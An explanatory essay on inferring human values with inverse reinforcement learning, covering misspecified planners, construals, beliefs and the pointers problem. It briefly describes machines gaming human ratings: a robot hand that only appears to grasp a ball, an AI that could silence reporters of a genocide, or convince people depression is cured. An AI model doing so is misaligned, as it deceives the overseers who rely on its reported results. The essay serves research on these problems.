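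Steiner thinks that people are like this. In the environment of his ancestors, he would behave like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. When Doritos are available he eats those, so an observer has to say instead that he wants things that taste good. If somebody pumped heroin into his brain, he would behave as though he wanted more heroin, and the observer would need anatomy and chemistry to predict that. Steiner thinks each description is useful within a range of environments, but that none of them captures his true values. Telling a machine to assume that humans are agents therefore doesn't tell it what they want, because the assumption doesn't specify which level of description to use. He would have the machine learn from people how they describe one another. He admits that these descriptions may fail in the unusual situations a powerful machine could create.

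Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that thermostat-like models are incomplete, because people who merely responded to stimuli would not write a book about control theory, the study of devices like thermostats. She argued that any model of humans rich enough to predict that they will build such models must treat some humans as agents. When Steiner brought up a microscopic simulation, she agreed that it would be an exception given enough computing power, but no human can use one. In practice, then, predicting people who build models requires taking the intentional stance. A weak chess player can't predict Garry Kasparov's moves, but can predict that he will beat a randomly chosen opponent, by treating him as someone who wants to win and is good at it.

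Steiner answered that a model could divide wanting among several psychological parts, which sometimes conflict, and still reproduce everything people say about their wants. Taylor doubted that anyone could use such a model to predict people cleverer than themselves. But she agreed that nobody can infer a single true want from a person's physical state, at least without much more psychology or philosophy.

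Taylor's argument gives an observer with limited resources a good reason to attribute wants to people, but it doesn't determine which wants to attribute. This hardly matters for Kasparov, because the rules of chess define winning, but no rules define what Steiner wants when he opens a bag of Doritos. Taylor also said that her point concerned human predictors and might not hold for an AI, which may be able to predict people in other ways.

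### What a wrong planner costs

An observer that has to assume something about the planner may assume the wrong thing. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, as people usually do. An observer that attributes everything to impatience might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again. Shah and colleagues, citing Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans (2017), warn that the wrong model of a bias can lead to arbitrarily bad performance.

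A gym membership allows an exact calculation. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe someone who can buy a membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). At either of the first two steps he can go home instead (0). Most IRL assumes exponential discounting, in which a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its full value. Studies of human behaviour suggest that people discount hyperbolically, for example by 1/(1 + t), which favours the immediate present much more strongly. Before he buys, the whole plan is worth

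−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so he buys. Once he has the membership, exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

so he goes home.

Exponential discounting is the only kind under which the passage of time never reverses a preference. An observer that assumes it can't represent the change of mind of a man who buys a gym membership intending to exercise, then goes home instead. If going home is worth 0 before or after he buys the membership, the observer has to conclude that buying it and not using it is worth at least 0 to him, and so that he is willing to pay for a membership he won't use. A machine that tried to help him based on this conclusion might sign him up for a second gym that he wouldn't use either.

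Skalse and Abate prove that even an observer who knows that he discounts hyperbolically generally can't use IRL to recover enough of the reward function to identify the right policy. It is also unclear which policy is right, because the plan he prefers includes exercise before he buys but not afterwards. A machine's designers need another normative assumption to decide which plan it should serve.

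Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even small errors about the planner can matter. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where the orders are opposite. At 0.5 the two are almost unrelated. If the observer assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor or transition function, it is not guaranteed to learn a reward function closer than 0.5 to the true one.

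The cause is that an observer can move reward from a later step to an earlier one without changing its predictions, but only at one particular discount factor. Take a man who can walk straight to his office, which is worth 0, or go by way of a bakery, and who chooses the bakery. Two reward functions, with invented numbers, might explain this:

| | Reward for reaching the bakery | Reward for going on to the office | Value of the detour at γ = 0.90 | Value of the detour at γ = 0.91 |
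| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | −1 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Second | 899 | −998 | 0.80 | −9.18 |

An observer that believes γ is 0.90 can't tell the two reward functions apart. If γ is actually 0.91, the detour is a serious mistake under the second reward function.

The second reward function is also absurd, which limits what the theorem proves. The analysis covers the worst case, so a single contrived counterexample is enough to remove the guarantee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest that the observer could consider a narrower set of reward functions, as long as it includes the true one. An observer with some idea of what people are like would never conclude that a man loves bakeries enormously and hates leaving them just as much, but it would have to get that idea from something other than his walk to work.

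Some mistakes do no harm, such as being wrong about how noisily the demonstrator chooses (the number α in the umbrella example). This error only rescales the rewards, so the observer's ranking of policies doesn't change. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a result for experts who are slightly mistaken about their objective. If a reward function close to the true one explains what the expert does in every environment, the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as the expert would. Someone who keeps buying gym memberships and never exercises probably doesn't meet that condition. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward and better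 models reduced them. So improving the model of the planner seems worth the effort even without a guarantee.

Researchers have been modelling human failings one at a time. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models irrational behaviour as the product of imperfect memory. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) deals with simulated drivers who have limited attention. It compares its method with a standard IRL model that assumes unlimited attention and can add a made-up reward for driving over patches of ice. When a driver overlooks the ice and drives over it, the natural explanation under that model is that the driver likes ice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that the demonstrator's way of choosing stays fixed, since a beginner's early moves are poor evidence of what she wants.

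An apparent failing may also be due to an incomplete record. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) considers settings such as healthcare, where the person who made a decision may have seen something that nobody wrote down. A good decision then looks like a bad one, and IRL learns a misleading reward from it. The paper's method searches for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions look optimal.

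A bias can even help an observer who knows about it learn what a person wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person stays away from a hole whatever the rewards beyond it, so the observer can't learn anything about those rewards from her path. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which one is larger.

### Learning the planner from data

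If every fixed assumption about human biases is likely to be wrong, the observer might learn the biases as well. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out doing this without any assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed as little as they could. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed, in one version of their method, that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks and, in the other, that the person is close to optimal.

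The simulated demonstrators moved around a grid of good and bad squares, where any step might send them sideways. A short-sighted demonstrator went to the nearest reward without considering the best one. An overconfident one took the shortest path past a dangerous area, and an underconfident one made a long circuit around it. Two others discounted hyperbolically. One of these gave in to a small reward on the way to a large one, while the other foresaw the temptation and took a longer, riskier path to avoid it.

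Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner. When the rewards for some tasks were known, they trained the network on those tasks until it reproduced the demonstrator's behaviour. They then froze it and searched for the rewards that would make it behave as the demonstrator did on the other tasks. Learning the planner this way could give better estimates than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting errors far outweighed the benefit of learning the planner. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of human rationality did better overall. Shah and colleagues recommend a compromise between learning from data and using what psychologists already know about biases.

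They expected their method to improve along with the networks, so its accuracy in 2019 is weak evidence about what is possible now. But a better network would still need the added assumptions. Unless it assumes that she is nearly optimal, or has some tasks with known rewards, it could still infer that she is working against her own wishes.

### Values that no choice reveals

Even with the right planner, an observer can learn only about wants that affect some choice, and many never do. John Wentworth gives the example of caring about people one will never meet. A woman can care whether a stranger on another continent is happy even if nothing she sees or does will ever depend on it. Similarly, de Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had an opportunity to run away from one.

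His answer is that people predict such values easily. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, yet he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because it would threaten things that nearly everyone values, such as health. Statistics alone wouldn't be enough. Spotify can guess whether he will like a band he has never heard because millions of other listeners provide precedents, but a new technology or an unheard-of catastrophe has none. He relies instead on the rational structure of people's values, in that people value many things as means to others.

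De Font-Reaulx gives a formula for this. Let r(o) be the value a person places on an outcome o for its own sake. Its total value to her is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x), summed over the outcomes x that o affects

where

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) P(x | o) + V(¬x) P(¬x | o)] − [V(x) P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x) P(¬x | ¬o)]

The first bracket is the value she expects from x if o happens, and the second is the value she expects from x if o doesn't happen. His example is Miriam, who gets a flu shot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that having flu is worth −10 to her and not having it 0, and that she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 30 per cent to 10 per cent. The impact of being vaccinated is then −1 − (−3) = 2. If she dislikes needles and r is −0.5, being vaccinated is worth 1.5 to her. If she believed she was immune, the impact would be 0 and she wouldn't get the shot.

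From the same visit to the clinic, standard IRL could infer a reward for being vaccinated, as if Miriam valued vaccination for its own sake. That reward would predict her next flu shot well enough, but a machine couldn't tell from it that she would also welcome a pill with the same effect, or clean air in her office. De Font-Reaulx objects that a utility function represents how much someone values an outcome but not why.

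His proposal lets the observer infer many more of the woman's values, but only if the observer has her basic values right, and it still has to infer those from her behaviour. If she values people's happiness for its own sake, the formula extends her concern to everyone on Earth, including Wentworth's stranger. But her kindness to the people around her fits at least two other basic values, the happiness of people she knows and the pleasant feeling of having been kind, and neither would give the stranger any weight. The observer could start from a prior about what people generally value, as de Font-Reaulx suggests, which would be a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

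The formula also assumes that people's values fit together the way rational calculation requires. De Font-Reaulx cites neuroscience in which expected-value calculations explain much of human motivation. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite a survey finding that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions, so people's values probably fit this pattern only loosely. The probabilities in the formula are also Miriam's own. If she wrongly believed that the vaccine gives people flu, the observer would need to know that before it could learn anything from her staying at home.

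## Inferring how the person sees the situation

An observer with a sensible theory of the planner still has to describe what the woman in the hallway wants. Charlie Steiner argued that particle physics is the wrong vocabulary for a friend's wish to eat a strawberry, and *The AI is the model* extends the argument to a trip to the gym. When Steiner wants to go, a machine should be able to look at the atoms and conclude "Charlie wants to go to the gym", but no particular arrangement of atoms is the thing he wants. He can want to go to the gym only within a description that contains "Charlie", "go" and "gym". Steiner writes that "abstraction is contagious", meaning that an observer who describes a person abstractly must also describe the person's surroundings abstractly.

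Steiner compares those surroundings to an umwelt, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular animal models it. A tick's umwelt consists largely of things to climb on and warm-blooded mammals, which it detects by their smell and body temperature. A person's umwelt contains gyms because people make plans that involve gyms. Umwelts can also differ between people. Most people see a door as something to open or lock, but an experienced thief may see it as something to get around.

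Steiner first hoped to extract something like a utility function from people, which a designer could then plug into any planner. He came to think that this function would have to score whole histories of the world, because people care about duration and change, and that it would be too big to build or use. A compressed version, he argued, would have to use people's own abstractions, and so would depend on most of the machine's model of the world. He gave no method for providing a machine with those abstractions. Researchers have made more progress on a narrower problem, in which the observer keeps its own description of the world and tries to infer which parts of it the person is taking into account.

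### Construals

A construal is the simplified picture of a situation that a person actually plans with. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people choose their construals by weighing usefulness against effort:

value of a construal c = U(π_c) − |c|

Here π_c is the best plan according to the construal, U(π_c) is how well that plan turns out in the real situation, and |c| is the number of details the construal includes. Someone who forgets about the couch can make a plan for pulling the coffee table across the living room that would work if the couch weren't there. The plan gets a low score because in the real room they fall over the couch.

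*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* gives the example of a driver who wants to pass the car ahead while another car is in the passing lane and a third is parked at the roadside. With invented numbers, the driver's options look like this:

| Cars in the construal | Real outcome | Details | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| car ahead | −40 | 1 | −41 |
| car ahead, car in passing lane | 10 | 2 | 8 |
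| all three | 10 | 3 | 7 |

The best construal leaves out the parked car, since thinking about it takes effort and doesn't change the plan.

Ho and colleagues tested the theory on 161 people, who steered a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They were generally more aware of the obstacles that, according to the theory, they should include. In a stricter test, 78 people had to remember which of two obstacles had been in the maze. Some of the mazes contained obstacles that mattered for planning but were far from the best route, so participants could not have noticed them just by passing nearby. The theory still predicted what people remembered. When the researchers combined it with ten other predictors, such as visual cues and standard models of search, removing it worsened the fit more than removing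 any of the others.

These results support the claim that people simplify according to what they need. Ho and colleagues leave the question of how people find a good construal to later research. A maze with seven obstacles has 128 possible construals, and comparing them all would take far more work than solving the full maze once.

### Alice and the bakery

If people plan with construals, an observer that assumes they plan with the full facts will misread them. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky et al., 2023) gives the example of someone standing in a bike lane. An observer that doesn't consider that she may be unaware of the lane could conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

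Their remedy is to infer the reward function and the construal together. Standard IRL assumes that the demonstrator plans with the true transition function T. Rane and colleagues replace it with T̃, the transition function she has in mind, and treat T̃ as another unknown:

P(R, T̃ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

The likelihood is the probability that someone who wanted R, and believed the world worked according to T̃, would have acted as the observed person did.

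Their main example is Alice, who wants a cup of coffee. She can go to a bakery that sells her favourite pastry or to a fast-food place with a queue and high prices. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through a building that happens to be unlocked. If Alice doesn't know this, she may go to the fast-food place even though she much prefers the bakery.

The inference can be done by hand with invented numbers. One morning the courtyard gate is open, and Alice goes to the bakery. On two other mornings the gate is shut, and she goes to the fast-food place. The observer initially thinks that she is equally likely to prefer either place, and as likely as not to know about the unlocked building. It also assumes that each morning she has a 95 per cent chance of doing what her preference and knowledge would lead her to do, and a 5 per cent chance of doing the opposite.

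| Prefers | Knows about the building | Gate open, goes to bakery | Gate shut, goes to fast food (each time) | All three mornings | Probability afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bakery | yes | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0024 | 0.25% |
| bakery | no | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.8574 | 90.25% |
| fast food | yes | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0451 | 4.75% |
| fast food | no | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0451 | 4.75% |

A standard IRL observer assumes that Alice knows about the building, so it considers only the two rows marked "yes". It gives the bakery a probability of 0.0024 / (0.0024 + 0.0451), or 5 per cent. The joint observer adds up the two bakery rows and gets about 90 per cent. A helpful machine would bring her a fast-food coffee if it reasoned like the standard observer, and would tell her about the unlocked building if it reasoned like the joint observer.

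Almost everything the joint observer knows about Alice's taste comes from the morning when the gate was open. Without that morning, it would think there was only a 33 per cent chance that she prefers the bakery, because she goes to the fast-food place under three of the four hypotheses whenever the gate is shut. The result also depends on what the observer initially thinks she knows. If it starts out 95 per cent sure that she knows about the building, the two preferences are equally likely after the three mornings. If it starts out 99 per cent sure, the chance that she prefers the bakery is 19 per cent. An observer therefore needs a good idea beforehand of what people in Alice's position usually know, because it can't learn this from watching her for three mornings.

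### How much a wrong picture can cost

Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much a machine can lose by ignoring construals. They compare a policy learned by an observer that allows for T̃ with one learned by an observer that assumes T. The difference in performance on the real task is at most

γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × mismatch

where R_max is the size of the largest reward. The mismatch comes from the state and action for which T and T̃ differ most. It is the sum of the differences between the probabilities they assign to each possible next state. If a door always opens and someone believes it opens nine times in ten, the mismatch is 0.1 for "open" plus 0.1 for "stays shut", or 0.2.

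With a discount factor of 0.9, a maximum reward of 1 and a mismatch of 0.2, the formula gives 0.9 / 0.01 × 0.2 = 18. Rewards between −1 and 1 add up to a discounted total between −10 and 10, so two policies can differ by at most 20. The formula therefore doesn't rule out a nearly maximal loss from a slightly wrong picture of the situation, though the actual loss may be much smaller. Alice thinks an open building is closed, so her mismatch is 2 and the formula gives 180, which is above the maximum of 20 and so rules nothing out.

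The formula comes from *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* by Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), who proved it for a somewhat different problem. Their expert sees its world correctly, but that world works differently from the learner's, as when a self-driving car learns from demonstrations on another model of car. They call the bound tight and support this with an example. Suppose the expert's car skids into a ditch one time in ten, and the learner's car never skids. A learner that tries to end up in each place as often as the expert did will steer into the ditch one time in ten. The mismatch is again 0.2, and with the same discount factor and rewards the loss is 1.8, a tenth of what the formula allows.

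Viano and colleagues also offer a remedy that doesn't require working out the expert's transition function. They train the learner as though an opponent sometimes took over the controls and made the worst possible move. With the right amount of interference, the loss in the example disappears. But choosing that amount requires knowing roughly how large the mismatch is, and too much interference makes the learner overcautious. Nobody could learn from this method, either, that Alice would like to hear about the unlocked building.

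### The maze experiments

To test whether ignoring construals causes errors in practice, Rane and colleagues modeled Alice's town as three mazes. Each maze has a pink goal, a yellow goal and several three-by-three blue blocks. The dark blue squares are impassable, but some blocks have light blue squares, called notches, that a person can walk through. The simulated demonstrators either understood the notches or treated every block as solid, and preferred either the pink goal or the yellow one. This gave four scenarios, each with one path through each maze.

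In the hard scenario, the demonstrator prefers pink but doesn't understand notches. She can reach the pink goal in only one of the three mazes, so she goes to the yellow goal in the other two. The standard IRL observer confidently inferred that she preferred yellow, while the joint observer correctly inferred that she preferred pink. When the demonstrator understood notches, the two observers did about equally well.

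A hundred people then watched the same paths and judged, true or false, whether each demonstrator realised she could walk through notches and whether she preferred pink to yellow. In the hard scenario 70 per cent got the preference right, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the other three. Across the scenarios, people's judgements of preference correlated at 0.970 with the joint observer's and 0.757 with the standard observer's.

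The correlations are weak evidence, because each is calculated from only four data points. By the usual approximation, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.13 to almost 1 for the joint observer and from −0.75 to 0.99 for the standard one. The result in the hard scenario is more informative, because 70 out of 100 people reached the opposite conclusion to the standard observer, far more than would be expected by chance.

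The instructions helped participants, though, by telling them that each person would always pick their preferred goal if they thought it was accessible, and that a goal might seem inaccessible to someone who wasn't paying attention to notches. This is the joint observer's theory in plain English. So the experiment is good evidence that people can reason this way when someone has explained the idea, although 30 per cent still got the answer wrong. It is weaker evidence that people do it unprompted.

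The joint observer had even more help, because Rane and colleagues wrote its two possible construals by hand. They acknowledge that this would not be enough in the real world, where there are countless more features to notice or miss. The short list also rules out silly explanations. If the observer could attribute any belief to Alice, it might infer that she preferred fast food and had mistaken the bakery for a burger bar on the morning the gate was open. Adding beliefs gives the observer more ways to explain the same behaviour, which makes it even harder to separate the planner from the reward.

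### Missing facts and missing concepts

Rane and colleagues present their results as evidence that a machine must share people's concepts before it can learn their values. But Alice has the concepts of a building, a door and a lock, and is only wrong about one building. In most of the cases the paper lists as applications, the person is also missing a fact rather than a concept. A driver who merges without seeing a car in the blind spot knows what a car is, and a surgeon who leaves an instrument inside a patient knows what instruments are.

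The mazes are closer to a case of missing concepts. Someone who overlooks one notch has made a mistake about that notch, but someone who treats every light blue square in three mazes as solid seems to be using one category, "block", where another person uses two. Grouping things differently counts as having different concepts under the definition used here.

The mathematics doesn't distinguish between the two cases. Ho and colleagues assume that the simplified task has the same states, actions and utilities as the full one, and that only the transitions differ. In the joint inference, T̃ is likewise a different set of probabilities for moves between the observer's own states. This works in the mazes because the observer's squares are smaller than the demonstrator's blocks, so the observer can represent her view by marking all nine squares of a block as solid. An observer whose map contained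 only whole blocks couldn't represent a person who understood notches, and would see her walk through a wall whenever she used one. An observer would have similar trouble if Alice avoided the building because she thought it was haunted, unless its states already included hauntings.

The experiments therefore show that an observer can badly misjudge what a person wants if it ignores what she believes or notices. They support the stronger claim about concepts only in the special case where her categories are coarser versions of the observer's. Steiner's argument concerns the general case, in which the observer might have no states that correspond to "gym".

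The difference affects how a machine could help. It could correct Alice's mistake with one sentence, but a person who lacks the relevant concept may need some teaching before she can understand the sentence.

### Inferring beliefs and wants together

If construals in these experiments are mainly beliefs about what leads to what, they belong to an older line of research. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built an observer that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and hyperbolic discounting together. In one of their examples, a man takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and eats at a vegetarian café. He may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed, or he may have taken the long route to avoid the temptation of a doughnut shop. The observer keeps both explanations and ties them to what he believed.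 It gives the noodles a high value only if he thought the noodle shop was open, since otherwise his route doesn't show whether he likes noodles.

Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this route in their own words and 31 people to explain a different one, in which the man heads for the café but ends up at a doughnut shop. They sorted the answers into four main types. For both routes, people and the observer agreed on the three most plausible types, though agreement on three out of four is a weak test. In another experiment, 50 people saw a man choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The observer gave a probability of 0.59 that he preferred the café, and 27 of the 50 people (54 per cent) thought that he did. Coin tosses would give about the same split, but the result does suggest that many people don't assume a man likes best whatever he chooses most often.

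A person can also be wrong about how the world responds to their actions. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) notes that people tend to underestimate inertia, and proposes learning a person's mistaken beliefs about physics from their actions. The observer first watches the person do tasks whose rewards it already knows, and finds the transition function under which their actions would have been nearly optimal. It then uses this function to infer what the person wants in other tasks. One task with known rewards is not enough, because the observer could explain any behavior by assuming the person believes that every action leads straight to the target.

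Reddy and colleagues also tried a method that learned the rewards and the mistaken physics at the same time. In a simulated grid world, it did better than guessing but much worse than the two-stage method. The Alice calculation involved only two possible beliefs, so this result suggests that it may not scale well.

They then tested the two-stage method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players tended to crash, as though they underestimated gravity, and the observer learned a version of the game that ran more slowly than the real one. It used this version to work out where each player expected the craft to go next, then fired whichever thrusters would take the craft there in the real game. With this help, the players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement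 "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

This makes it plausible that the observer had learned something about the players' intentions. Whether it had learned their beliefs is less clear. A player who understood the gravity perfectly but had slow fingers might crash in much the same way. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which could help any player.

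The more recent *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* infers what a person overlooks. It adds weights to Ho and colleagues' theory that make a driver more or less likely to notice each kind of object. Someone who learned to drive in southern California may overlook ice even when it matters, whereas the theory by itself implies that people notice whatever is worth noticing. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different weights and tried to recover the weights from their driving. They did this fairly well for ice and traffic cones but less well for parked cars, because hitting one was penalized so heavily that even drivers who tended to ignore parked cars usually paid attention to them.

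In one scenario, drivers who overlooked ice crossed two icy patches about equally often. The closest match IRL could produce, even with an invented reward for ice, was a noisier driver who crossed the first patch and largely avoided the second. So a wrong assumption about attention can prevent IRL from reproducing the behaviour, which gives an observer a chance to notice the error. In Alice's case the observer may miss it, because "she prefers fast food" fits two mornings out of three and the third can be put down to noise.

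The method also worked in ten traffic scenes from the self-driving company Waymo, with about 12 minutes of driving per simulated driver. But the simulated drivers chose one construal at the start of each scene and kept it, and the observer already knew what they wanted. The researchers leave it to future work to infer wants and attention together and to test the method on human drivers.

Sometimes the observer, rather than the person, is missing facts, as with the incomplete healthcare records that Benac and colleagues considered. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare IRL with the methods economists use to estimate preferences from behaviour. They report that economists explain the apparent randomness of people's choices by facts the observer is missing.

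*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) uses this idea to learn about the world from a person's actions. Its observer assumes that the person knows the true state of the environment. The observer lists every combination of a goal and a starting state, and after each action it multiplies the weight of each combination by the probability of that action given that combination. This method would treat the woman in the hallway taking an umbrella as evidence of rain, and Alice's actions as evidence that the building is locked. An observer has to decide in each case whether the person knows more or less than it does.

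Rawat and Rust also describe what they believe is the largest published real-world use of IRL, which learned people's route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. The recommendations based on it improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent, so IRL can evidently be useful without a model of what each traveller knows. But a driver who has never heard of a side street leaves the same record as one who dislikes it, so IRL can infer a dislike that doesn't exist. More trips won't correct this error if most drivers don't know about the street.

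What a person knows also changes over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that Evans and colleagues treat the person's policy as fixed. If Alice discovers the unlocked building one day and starts going to the bakery every morning, an observer that assumes a fixed policy may conclude that her taste was mixed all along.

### Judging instead of acting

The same problem arises when a person judges a machine's behaviour instead of acting herself. Developers often train AI systems on human ratings, and a rating reflects what the person thinks the system did. In a 2017 experiment by Amodei and colleagues, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to have grasped it, so people gave it a good rating. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for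 Scalable Oversight*, propose treating such a rating as a judgement of the behaviour the person believed she saw.

They suppose that she thinks in terms of features, such as "the hand grasped the ball", and likes each feature to some degree. Write R(ω) for how much she likes feature ω, and b(ω) for how strongly she believes it to be present in what she saw. Her rating is then

rating = Σ b(ω) × R(ω), summed over her features

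If the observer knows what she believed, it can infer what she likes from her ratings. Suppose she gives one video a 5, believing that the hand grasped the ball smoothly, and another a 3, believing that the hand grasped the ball but moved jerkily. Then grasping is worth 5 to her and jerkiness is worth −2, even if the hand in the first video never touched the ball. If she had seen only jerky grasps, the observer would know that the two values add up to 3, but not how much each contributes. Lang and Forré prove that this kind of ambiguity disappears if her beliefs about the videos cover enough different combinations of features.

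Unlike T̃, these features are the person's own and needn't match the states of the machine's environment, which brings the method closer to what Steiner asked for. But the method is hard to use, because nobody has a list of a person's features. Lang and Forré show that the observer can use a different set of features if a linear translation turns them into the person's features in a way that fits her beliefs, and if the ratings leave no ambiguity about the value of the observer's features. They suggest building such a set from the internal representations of large AI models, but they haven't tested this. It would work only if those representations contained something corresponding to each feature she cares about, including any that correspond to nothing in the world.

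## Matching a person's concepts to the AI's model of the world

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth asks what it would mean for something in the world, or in an AI's model of it, to correspond to something a person cares about. He considers someone who values the happiness of ghosts. She cares whether the ghosts are happy, not just whether she thinks they are, and a machine meant to help her has to decide what to do if there are no ghosts.

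### Wanting things that exist in a model

Wentworth makes the problem as easy as he can by replacing the human with an ideal reasoner. She has a causal model of the world, updates it perfectly and always takes the action with the highest expected utility, so none of the difficulties about irrational planners apply to her. In effect, she scores each action a by

expected utility of a = Σ P(λ | a) × u(λ), summed over the possible values λ of her latent variables

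The probabilities P and the utility function u both belong to her own model of the world. Her eyes and ears detect only light and sound, from which she infers trees, cars and other people. Her utility function is about these inferred things, not about the light and sound. It isn't about atoms or quantum fields either, since people had values long before anyone had heard of them.

She also cares about the true values of these variables, whatever her estimates are. If a friend went missing ten years ago, she may hope that he is living happily somewhere, though she will probably never find out. She doesn't have to think about every stranger whose happiness she values. To choose between two actions, she only has to compare what they change, so she never needs to calculate her total utility.

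This suggests that the machine should aim at the real state of the world and ignore her estimates. But u is defined only over the variables in her model, and some of these, like the mood of the ghosts, have no real state. The pointers problem is to determine which things in the world, or in another world-model, if any, correspond to her latent variables, and what makes a correspondence the right one. Wentworth chose the name because people's latent variables feel to them like pointers to real things.

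A machine that aims at her estimates can go badly wrong. In Wentworth's example, it shows her pictures from several possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a country that seldom makes the news. Unless a picture happens to show a mass grave, she will rank this world as highly as a peaceful one. With invented numbers, suppose that a genocide is worth −100 to her and peace 0, and that she sees a 1 per cent chance of a hidden genocide in any world whose pictures look fine:

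| World | Her rating | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| peace | −1 | 0 |
| genocide in the news | −100 | −100 |
| genocide that nobody reports | −1 | −100 |

A machine that learns from the ratings can raise the second world's score just as much by silencing the reporters as by stopping the killing.

The AI could ask the person to rank its possible actions instead of pictures. She would then have to predict what the actions lead to. She can't do this for complicated actions, and some may not fit into her model of the world. Wentworth doubts that premodern thinkers could have fitted genetic engineering into their models.

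The machine must therefore either plan with her model and make her mistakes about how the world works, or plan with its own, better model, in which the things she values may not be defined. Its designers can improve its model, but they can't choose the one she uses.

Wentworth considers this problem the main conceptual barrier to aligning AI, except for machines that purely imitate people, but he doesn't think it is hopeless. Trees are a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an alien with a very different world-model could still notice that examining one tree helps it learn about others.

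### Ghosts and depression

The ghost example puzzled some readers, because if there are no ghosts, none of them can be unhappy, and the machine can apparently ignore them. In January 2021 Abram Demski, whose earlier writing had given Wentworth the name of the problem, offered a stronger version. Suppose nearly everyone a woman knows tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and they justify honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives this way. A machine might correctly predict how she would behave if she learned the truth. But she might not trust that reaction herself, and might want to think for a long time, or get philosophical help, before deciding what to value in a world without ghosts. How much this matters depends on how many of her values depend on her belief in ghosts. If she would protect her children even without that belief, the machine can safely keep helping her do that.

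Demski's other example is depression, which involves no false beliefs about the supernatural. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, whereas many psychologists regard it as a set of problems that reinforce one another. A machine might model all these problems and their links in detail but have no variable for depression. If people asked it to get rid of depression, it could convince them that depression had been cured, which is a version of the hidden genocide, or it could use their cruder model and treat them less well than it could with its own.

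Wentworth saw the task as translating between two world-models. Demski objected that a good translation may not exist, in which case the machine should do something better than act on the least bad one. He proposed starting from the perspective of the person who wants help. She may believe that a psychiatrist with a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression judges the condition better than she does. She could likewise come to believe that a machine's estimates about depression are more accurate than hers, even if its model looks nothing like her own. Under his proposal, the machine should pursue her values using models that, by her standards, track what she cares about.

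This gives "the right correspondence" a sensible meaning when no variable in the machine's model matches hers. It also depends heavily on her ability to tell a machine that tracks depression from one she merely trusts.

Demski distinguishes this mismatch of ontologies from several related problems. One is that behaviour fits too many utility functions, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved. Another is that people lack the processing power to evaluate everything they care about, so even someone who shared the machine's ontology could overlook a genocide. Solving the pointers problem would not solve either of these.

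### When an agent changes its own model

An agent can run into the same trouble on its own, just by learning. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) gives the example of a machine that believes in classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The machine then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The agent's utility function is defined over the states of a model it no longer uses, so the agent can't plan until it translates the function into terms of its new model.

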